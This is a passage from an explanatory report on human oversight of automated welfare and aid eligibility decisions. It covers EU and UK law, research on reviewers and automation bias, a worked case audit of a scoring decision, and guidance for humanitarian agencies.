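In the example, R₁ contains only the assets and R₂ only the home. An explanation that cites only the assets fails because it includes nothing from R₂. If every reason for refusal shared one fact, citing that fact would be enough.

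Arunkumar V translated seven sets of rules into software, including those for American food stamps, student aid and public housing. For six of the seven, at least 95 per cent of possible refusals with several reasons had no single reason that gave valid recourse. Twenty language models then explained refusals made by the software. When several reasons applied, the strongest commercial models gave valid recourse in 92 to 99 per cent of cases, and small open models in 23 to 70 per cent. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged 84 per cent.

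Asking a model to tell the person what to change made almost no difference in the three small models tested this way. Asking for every rule behind the refusal worked much better, raising the success rate of every open model that had started below 90 per cent by between 14 and 61 percentage points. An agency that combines several runs to tell people what to change should keep every reason given in any run, provided someone checks them. If the assets appear as a reason in three runs and the home in two, a majority rule leaves the home out of the letter even though it is still an obstacle to the family's application.

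The study also used language models to rate the explanations. When the models were asked whether the reasons were correct, their ratings barely distinguished valid recourse from invalid. The best model scored 0.62 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The same model scored 0.97 when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A panel of human experts who are asked only whether a letter is accurate might also miss invalid recourse.

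Recourse validity is a generous measure, because it counts an explanation as valid even if the applicant would have to guess which change to make. When the author applied the changes that three small models proposed, only 17 to 21 per cent of explanations led to approval. The study used simplified rules and involved no real applicants, so it can't show how families would respond. Some families cannot change the outcome, for instance when citizenship is one of the obstacles. A letter should make this clear before they sell a car or spend their savings trying to qualify.

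### Can an unfaithful rationale be useful?

Some scholars think a rationale need not describe how the software works. Esposito (2022), whom Namazov and colleagues cite, argues that decisions need explaining, not the internal processes of machines. Similarly, an appeal judge examines the reasons in a judgment, not the first judge's thoughts.

The argument is strong when clear rules settle the case, because an official can verify the answer herself. Fok and Weld want explanations to make this possible. A letter based on the housing rules would help the family even if a model had first flagged their application because of its postcode. Arunkumar V recommends building such explanations from the decision rules.

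It is much weaker when the model's own judgement determines the result, as in the St. Louis rankings. No rule fixes how to weigh three weeks in a car against a child's age, so an official has nothing to check the order against. An unfaithful rationale would then hide why one family ranked below another, and neither the caseworker nor the family would know what to challenge.

A supervisor can test a stated reason by applying it to other files. If the reason given for a family's low rank is that the mother earns a wage, the supervisor can look up families in similar circumstances where the mother earns a similar wage. If most of them ranked high, the wage does not explain the decision, and someone should find out what does before the family loses its place.

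## What the law requires of reviewers and explanations

A family may have no right to learn the actual reason for a decision, even when a supervisor finds that the stated reason does not explain it. In the European Union, that right depends partly on whether the law counts the decision as automated, and a decision may count as automated even if an official signed it.

### When a score counts as the decision

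Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene, to comment and to contest the decision. A benefit office would normally need a law authorising such decisions. Charities based in the EU must follow the GDPR even when they handle data about people elsewhere, while UN agencies generally rely on their immunity and their own data rules.

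On a literal reading, an agency could avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "confirm". The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

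The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because lenders drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A narrower reading would have left people like OQ without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have had to explain it, because only the bank would have made a decision. The bank generally could not explain the score.

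It is unclear how far this extends to a benefit office that calculates its own scores, since such an office both makes the decision and holds the information. But the Court's point about influence still applies if officials reject nearly everyone below the cut-off. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. A claimant would need similar evidence of how officials use the office's scores, which a log of overrides could provide.

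Suppose 1,000 applicants scored below the cut-off last year and officials approved 12 of them anyway. They refused the other 98.8 per cent, much as lenders refused loans to people with low scores. If officials had approved 200, the comparison with lending would be weak. These approval rates show how far outcomes depend on the score, but not how well officials check it.

### What an agency has to explain

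When a decision falls under Article 22, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the Court's ruling on what this means. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

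The Court ruled that the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation has to be short and clear, so sending her an algorithm would not be enough. The firm might meet the requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

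The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful. In the invented case of the family who scored 48, the rationale about the motorbike and the brick walls would not be. A better letter would tell the family that without the son's earnings they would have scored 51 and qualified. This would give them something to dispute, although it would still leave out the nine points they lost because of their district. The Court did not specify how many such alternative scenarios an explanation must include.

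### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, can apply whether or not a decision is solely automated. Its main duties cover "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and some AI used in asylum and migration. The Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would therefore probably not cover a fixed formula like Robodebt's, though the GDPR would.

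Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

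Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess, before they first use a system, how it could harm people's fundamental rights, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. Under Article 86, someone significantly harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help people whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out because an official, rather than the system, made the decision. But explaining a system's role may require much less detail than explaining the procedure it applied.

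These duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date for benefit systems and other stand-alone high-risk uses is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86, which is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems but depends on that chapter's definition of them.

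Older systems may have longer to comply. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into line. According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, AI in the EU's large shared databases on borders, visas and asylum has until the end of 2030 if it is in service before August 2027.

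The same amendment weakened a training duty already in force. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The amendment also made system audits easier by allowing organisations that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency could use such data to check whether a deduction for one district falls mainly on one ethnic group.

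### A benefit score confirmed in two minutes

Suppose the invented official works in an EU country in December 2026. A machine-learning model produces the score, and national law requires an official to make every decision. She opens the family's file, reads the score and the rationale, and confirms the rejection two minutes later without reading the front-desk note about the son. She has had half a day of training and can override the score if she writes a justification. The office has never assessed the system's effects on people's rights. Its letter to the family repeats the rationale and does not mention the software.

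| Duty | In force? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: keep personal data accurate and up to date | Yes | Clearly breached, because the office had the note and used the old entry |
| GDPR: make no solely automated decision without legal authority | Yes | Disputed |
| GDPR: explain the logic actually applied, on request | If the decision counts as automated | Breached if the office gives only the unfaithful rationale |
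| AI Act: support staff's understanding of AI | Yes | Probably met |
| AI Act: give reviewers competence, training, authority and support | From December 2027 | Disputed, because she can override the score but has little time or help |
| AI Act: assess effects on rights before use | From December 2027 | Would be clearly breached by a new system |
| AI Act: tell people about the system | From December 2027 | Would be clearly breached |

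The clearest breach is the incorrect entry about the family's son, which is unrelated to automation. The family can demand that the office correct it without proving how the official reached her decision.

On the disputed question under Article 22, the office would argue that she had the power to reject the recommendation and that an experienced official can settle a simple case in two minutes. EU law sets no minimum time. The family would reply that everything she considered came from the system, so her involvement added nothing to its output. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities supports the family, since it requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The EDPS recommendation to presume automation also supports them, but the EDPS offers it as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

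The family has the better argument here, because the official did not read the only contrary evidence. In other cases, review time alone would prove little. A court could learn more by comparing how long officials spend on simple and complicated files. If they spend two minutes on both, they are probably not reading the notes.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Most of these rules assume that a person with enough authority and training can catch the software's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and papers about American risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found these documents by searching for recent laws and reading the literature, so the counts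 are a better guide to the main approaches than to how common each one is worldwide.

Green first objects that little evidence supports any of the three. A limit on solely automated decisions does not affect the many public systems in which a person already makes the final decision. A right to request human review afterwards leaves people who have already been harmed to seek it themselves. Discretion can also make decisions worse. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

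Green thinks that "meaningful" review is no more reliable, because explanations can increase trust in wrong advice and training does not eliminate automation bias. Some evidence points the other way, including the later child-protection trial in Colorado and the case Green mentions of Allegheny County's staff, who corrected many faulty scores. Results that vary this much between settings are a reason to test each arrangement before relying on it.

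The second objection is that a promise of human oversight leads people to accept flawed tools and shifts the blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". He had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, although the department's leaders had chosen the technology.

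Green also criticizes a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score has no purpose if it is not allowed to change any decisions, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so. This is a strong criticism of the court's reasoning but a weaker one of oversight in general, since a reviewer can reasonably let a score change some decisions and not others.

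Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not answer an objection to the system's purpose. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, opposed scoring welfare applicants at all. Perfect reviewers might make such an objection less likely to succeed, because the agency could point to their low error rate.

### Asking permission first

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in two stages before they use it. In the first, the agency explains in writing why the tool is suitable. The proposal would ban some uses. For the rest, the case for an algorithm weakens the more a decision depends on individual circumstances and the less trustworthy the tool is. The agency must also show, through experiments with lay people and then with staff like its own, that reviewers can do what it expects of them and that decisions improve. After launch, it would keep checking, for example by comparing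 overrides between racial groups.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency cannot use the tool without approval. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 departments have needed the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. State and national agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they responded.

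Article 27 of the AI Act comes closest to this, but the agency writes its own assessment and only has to notify a regulator. The agency does not need public approval or an experiment showing that its reviewers catch mistakes. The office in the invented case could comply by describing its official and her override button.

Public approval may not protect people with little political power. A council may approve a tool that harms an unpopular minority, and refugees in a camp usually cannot vote for anyone who controls their rations. Two rounds of experiments would also take too long in an emergency. Requiring evidence is easier to defend, because an aid agency could give its staff a few dozen old files with known mistakes and see within a day how many of the mistakes they find.

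### Fair and biased advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested reviewers in this way in an experiment for the European Commission, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted how well an applicant would perform.

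Next, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources chose whom to lend to or hire from 12 pairs of these applicants. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

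The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory advice equally often. Those deciding alone tended to favour women. Those using the fair system did not, and those using the generic system discriminated against women. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

The software had little influence on participants, however. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and someone who ignored the grades would do so about half the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either system every time. Such weak influence also makes it harder to detect whether people treat good and bad advice differently.

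The paper concludes that people overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. However, those preferences affected choices about equally with the fair system, the generic one and no system at all. The best-supported finding is that the warning did not lead users of the discriminatory system to rely on it less than others relied on the fair one. This is a problem for any agency that expects a notice about bias to protect its clients.

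### Better oversight or less of it

Gaudeul and colleagues would keep the reviewers, but recommend giving them guidance and feedback, checking their overrides and monitoring results. The 13 participants they interviewed tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they did not learn whether their decisions had been right. The Commission's summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), also calls for a system of oversight that does not depend on individuals alone.

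Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, argue that people should stay involved in decisions because, besides catching bias, they can be held accountable and can respond with empathy to circumstances that a fixed standard misses. In their view, the AI Act only partly supports these aims because it lacks rules on oversight by the organisation as a whole and on how long human oversight should last.

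The reply is partly persuasive, because without the official the hypothetical family would have nobody who could read the front-desk note. But she can fairly answer for the decision only if she has time to read the note, and empathy is of little use if she sees only a score and a button. A concrete improvement would be more useful than a general duty to be vigilant, and the EDPS suggests one: welfare software should recognise conflicting records and pass those cases to a person. Here, a check that compared the form with the note would stop the file before she could confirm it.

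Green also wants to keep human oversight, but disagrees with the Commission's researchers about what to do until there is evidence that it works. The researchers want to improve oversight of systems already in use, whereas Green would not let an agency use a system until the agency had shown that oversight works. Green's approach is safer for decisions about food or rent, because mistakes harm families while the agency learns. The exception is when the existing method is clearly worse and people cannot wait.

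### Britain and South Africa

Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so having someone approve it without reviewing it does not change its status. British agencies now have less reason to disguise automated decisions with token approvals, but people have lost the general protection against automated decisions.

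A court case in South Africa concerns the Social Relief of Distress grant, for which no official reviews applications. People with little or no income can apply only online, and software checks their bank accounts for incoming money. Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa, writing in the Daily Maverick, a South African news site, describe an unemployed applicant whose relatives send money for an aunt's funeral. The software counts the deposits as means of support, regardless of their purpose, and rejects the claim. Loans and money held for someone without a bank account can also lead to rejection.

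In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against several of the grant's rules, including the online-only application and the bank check. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. The Global Center on AI Governance joined the case as a friend of the court. It argued that the constitution requires special care when the state automates welfare decisions, and that South African data protection law guarantees human intervention and a clear explanation. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa are lawyers at the legal centre that represented the organisation. Their article appeared after the hearing and reports no judgment.

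They accept that automation helps an agency with millions of applications. The state could keep most of that benefit and still ask applicants about a deposit before rejecting them. Officials would then need to review only the disputed answers. The applicant in the example could explain that the money had paid for a funeral.

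## How to audit one recommendation: a worked example

An official who asks an applicant about a deposit before rejecting her is doing a small case audit, because he is comparing one fact with its source. A fuller audit can start from the invented family that scored 48, two points short of the 50 needed for cash assistance. Suppose the official confirms the rejection after two minutes, without opening the front-desk note saying that the grown son has moved out. The mother appeals, and three weeks later the file reaches a second official, who has the authority to reverse the decision.

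### The record

The second official can find out what went wrong only if the office has kept more than the score. The table lists the records she needs, with invented entries.

| Item | Entry in the family's file |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Application form of 9 January, which lists a grown son with wages; front-desk note of 20 February that he has moved out |
| Formula | Version 3.2 |
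| Score and cut-off | 48 and 50 |
| Uncertainty | Two interviews with the same family typically give scores 3 points apart |
| Rationale on the screen | Motorbike, brick walls, weekly phone credit |
| What the first official saw, and when | She opened the score and the rationale at 10.14 on 3 March, and never opened the form or the note |
| Decision and reasons | She confirmed the rejection at 10.16 and gave no reasons |

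The version matters because the second official will want to rerun the formula. If the office has kept only a newer version, a different score might come from the update rather than the family's circumstances. The uncertainty shows that the two missing points mean little, since a second interview could easily have put the family above the line. The times and dates show that the note was already in the file when the first official rejected the claim.

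### Six checks in order

The second official reads the form and the note with the score hidden, then writes down a provisional view that the family probably qualifies unless the son still supports them. Doing this first makes her less likely to drift towards the software's answer, but it may also make her stubborn. In Douglas County, child-protection teams that had settled on an answer before seeing the risk score mostly found reasons to dismiss the score. She therefore notes what her view depends on and leaves the decision open.

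Next she checks any input that could change the result against its source. She starts with the son because the file has conflicting entries about him. She phones the mother, who says he left in February, and finds in the public register that he now lives in another town. This check catches entries that are mistyped, wrong or out of date, but not accurate entries that skew the formula's result, such as a metal roof that a charity paid for.

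She then changes one input at a time in a copy of the file and reruns the formula. Removing the son raises the score to 51, but changing the facts cited in the rationale barely affects it, so the rationale does not explain the rejection. Testing one change at a time can miss mistakes that matter only in combination. For example, a family five points short might have two wrong entries worth three points each. She therefore finishes by correcting every confirmed mistake at once and rerunning the formula.

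The family may also have needs that the form does not cover. *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a set of tools for aid agencies, gives the example of a scoring tool that underestimates the needs of disabled people with jobs because it has no variable for the costs of disability. When the second official asks about other expenses, the mother mentions medicine for her daughter, which no question on the form covers.

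Blank answers need the same attention, because a formula may treat them as zeros. Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, describes a similar problem with whole regions. In several forecasting projects, the places with the weakest data were also the most vulnerable, and the software sometimes underestimated their risk.

By now the second official wants to approve the claim, so she asks herself what evidence would change her mind. If the son were sending most of his wages home, his departure would make little difference to the family. She asks the mother, who shows her one small transfer on her phone since he left. Asking what would change her mind about a conclusion she already likes helps protect against selective adherence.

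Finally, she records her reasons: the son left before the decision, the corrected score is 51, and he sends little money. She would have written just as much if she had upheld the rejection. The office pays the family from the date of the first decision and corrects the son's entry in its main database so the next assessment does not repeat the mistake. It also writes to the family with the real reason for each decision.

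### What the appeal leaves unchanged

While rerunning the formula, the second official also found that the original score would have been 57 in a different district. She cannot tell from one file whether this nine-point deduction is fair. Suppose a neighbour scores 45 and every entry on his form is correct. He would score 54 without the deduction, but his file could pass all six checks and he would still receive nothing.

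| Check | Errors it can catch | What only a system audit can show |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view before seeing the score | Advice that conflicts with the file | Prejudices that the officials and the formula share |
| Verify decisive inputs at source | Wrong or outdated entries | How many families a faulty data source affects |
| Change an input and rerun | A rationale that does not explain the result | Whether the formula's weights are justified |
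| Look for facts the formula never had | Needs that the form does not cover | How many eligible families never reached the list |
| Ask what would reverse the result | One-sided reasoning | Whether some groups more often get the benefit of the doubt |
| Record reasons either way | A decision that its author cannot defend | Whether officials override the same score more often for some groups |

The checks also cannot show whether 50 is the right cut-off. The second official can still send the result for the district to whoever audits the system. A few dozen similar reports would be a good reason to compare rejections across districts.

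### Can an office afford this?

Suppose the office has five officials who each clear 40 files a day at ten minutes a file, or 200 files in 2,000 minutes altogether. All six checks take about 20 minutes per file. Reading the file, forming a view and writing down a reason take six minutes, and the phone call, the register, the reruns and the extra questions take the other 14. Running every check on every file would take 4,000 minutes a day, so the office would need five more officials.

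With its present staff, the office could do the six-minute part for everyone and spend what is left on full checks:

time for short checks = 200 × 6 = 1,200 minutes

full checks possible = (2,000 − 1,200) ÷ 14 = 57 files

It could use 40 of these on files with conflicting records or scores just below the cut-off, and the other 17 on files chosen at random. Random selection is needed because a formula can be badly wrong about a family whose score is far from the cut-off. Over 20 working days, the randomly chosen files would total 340. If 17 of them contained a mistake, the office could estimate that between about 3 and 7 per cent of the apparently safe files do.

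Now suppose that 20 of the day's 200 recommendations are wrong, 12 of them among the 40 suspicious files and eight among the other 160. If the full check always finds the mistake, officials need about 47 extra minutes per mistake found in the suspicious files and 280 per mistake found in the rest. An office with no extra staff should start with the suspicious files.

The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a short guide from May 2026, goes further and claims that checking always costs less than acting on a mistake. It offers no evidence for this and doesn't account for the checks that find nothing. But the claim may well hold here. If an official's time costs $10 an hour, 280 minutes cost about $47. A family wrongly refused $100 a month for a year loses $1,200. On these figures the office should hire more officials, because telling the current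 five to be more careful would not give them the 2,000 extra minutes.

### Testing reviewers with known mistakes

The calculation assumed that a full check always finds the mistake, and an office should test that assumption. It could take 100 closed files whose right answers it has established independently, then attach a wrong recommendation to 20 and a right one to the other 80. The reviewer scores a hit when she overrides a wrong recommendation and a false alarm when she overrides a right one.

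Neither rate is enough alone, since a reviewer who overrides everything scores 100 per cent on both. Psychologists combine the two in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often. If she catches 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations and overrides eight of the 80 right ones, then

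d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.8

The table compares her with a more suspicious colleague and shows what might happen if a manager warned her that people trust software too much.

| | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | d′ | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 14 | 8 | 1.8 | 14 |
| First reviewer after the warning | 17 | 17 | 1.8 | 20 |
| Suspicious colleague | 18 | 40 | 1.3 | 42 |

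Accepting every recommendation would leave 20 wrong decisions. The colleague has the best hit rate but ends up with more than 40. After the warning, the first reviewer catches three more mistakes but makes nine new ones. She overrides more readily but is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, so her d′ stays the same. The change could still be worthwhile if the mistakes she catches would have left families without food and the new ones are payments to families slightly above the line. To raise her d′, the office would have to give her something that helps her tell them apart, such as the front-desk note or time to phone.

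Results for one person are imprecise. With 20 wrong recommendations, a d′ of 1.8 has a margin of about 0.7 either way, so the difference between the two reviewers could be due to chance. The test is better suited to comparing teams or procedures. An office could teach the six checks to half its staff, chosen at random, and see whether they achieve a higher d′ than the others and how much longer they take. If someone scores 0 or 100 per cent, z has no finite value. The usual correction is to add half a case to the number of overrides and one case to the number of files.

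A test in which one recommendation in five is wrong also keeps people unusually alert. For a more realistic result, the office could add one altered file to every 50 that an official handles. An official who handles 40 files a day would then see about 16 altered ones a month. Airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Staff should know that some files are altered but not which ones, and the office must remove these files before they trigger a payment or a letter. The planted faults should also vary, because an official who spots outdated wages may still miss a fact missing from the form.

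### Guidance for aid agencies

The CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication with people in crises, developed the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI (*SAFE AI*) with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. The British government funded the work. In the main volume, also called *SAFE AI* (2026), McElhinney and colleagues sort uses of AI into three tiers of risk. The middle tier includes tools that influence targeting under human oversight, and the top tier includes those that directly affect people's access to assistance.

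The invented scoring formula fits the descriptions of both the middle and top tiers. McElhinney and colleagues recommend an extra step before staff can accept an output, with a brief reason for accepting as well as for overriding, only for the top tier. An agency that regards its official as a reliable safeguard might choose the middle tier and so leave out the measures that would help make her reliable. McElhinney and colleagues advise agencies to pick the higher tier when in doubt, which would settle the choice if agencies follow the advice.

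Under the framework, a project team builds the system, a separate body approves it, and a named senior person can pause or stop it, which is a sensible division of work. In the two upper tiers, the agency reviews its override records every three months and asks staff whether they can override the system in practice. If they cannot, it looks for causes such as time pressure or lack of authority. McElhinney and colleagues also tell agencies to use supplier contracts to secure the right to audit and logs good enough to investigate a disputed result. Auditors could use those logs for the reruns in a case audit.

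The framework's central document, the Transparency Card, covers the system as a whole. The second official could use it to learn the formula's known limits and who is responsible for the district deduction, but she would still need the family's own record. Surveys and override records also reveal little about whether staff notice mistakes. Planting errors would measure this directly. Asking the model for its reasoning, one of the suggested remedies for automation bias, is a weak one. In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, a language model's arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible.

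Cost is another obstacle. McElhinney and colleagues cite a 2025 industry estimate of £100,000 to £150,000 for one thorough outside assessment, more than most aid agencies could pay. Testing five officials on 100 files each would take about 83 hours of staff time. A small agency could afford that, though the test would not replace the outside assessment, which covers security, privacy and much else.

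The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's guide for ordinary aid workers advises them to compare outputs with trusted sources and ask what local context is missing, which corresponds to two of the six checks. It also says agencies should make overriding easy and match the reviewer to the decision, since a protection specialist and a data analyst will notice different things. Its advice on records is less useful because it tells agencies to document every override but does not mention acceptances. An office that followed it exactly would have no explanation of the family's first rejection. Like Poland's clerks, its staff would also have more to write when they disagreed with the software than when they agreed.

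CDAC also wants people outside the agency to take part. In *Community-in-the-loop*, McElhinney points out that the human in the loop could be a technical adviser at headquarters. She argues that people affected by a crisis should help design and oversee the systems used on them, know when automation influences a decision, and have a way to get human review. Residents of district 14 might know that the water pipes counted in their favour have been dry for a year, which neither official could find in a file. They would be most useful in a system audit, where they could question the indicators without reading their neighbours' private details. In a case audit, the applicant is usually the one with that kind of knowledge, but someone has to phone her to get it.

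Such involvement is rare. McElhinney and colleagues, who held discussions with 193 people in Kakuma and Kalobeyei in December 2024, write that aid agencies consult people but mostly do not let them share in decisions. They also report that agencies had sometimes ignored what residents told them in earlier consultations.

Neither CDAC nor the Academy reports evaluating whether its advice leads to better decisions. The International Rescue Committee, an aid agency, piloted AI-written answers for its public information service, which provides some evidence of what reviewers face. About 75 per cent of the answers met the agency's quality standards, so staff had to review answers before sending them out. The agency does not report how many of the faulty answers staff caught.

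### Paperwork without power

Critics could fairly object that all this adds forms without giving anyone more power. An official might write a reason for each of her forty files and still have no time to phone a family. She might report the district deduction every week and never get an answer, like the Allegheny County staff who stopped sending feedback about bad scores. The agency could then show donors the paperwork as proof of careful oversight. McElhinney and colleagues concede that their framework creates no binding obligations and that, for now, the agencies using it monitor themselves and approve their own systems. An independent audit body is planned but still needs funding.

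One reply is that records can enable someone else to act later. The Royal Commission used old drafts and emails to trace responsibility for Robodebt, and the second official could reverse the rejection because the file showed what the first had seen. But the records were useful only because the Commission, an outside body, could demand documents and the second official could overturn the decision on appeal.

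An office can meet more of the objection by giving staff the power to act on what they record. An official who notes a conflict in a file should be able to hold that file past the end of the day, and one who confirms a wrong input should be able to correct it herself. When ten case audits in a month trace rejections to the same deduction, the person responsible for the formula should have to justify or suspend it within two weeks. An office that cannot grant such powers should still keep the automatic log, which takes none of the officials' time, and let them use the time saved on forms to read the front-desk notes.
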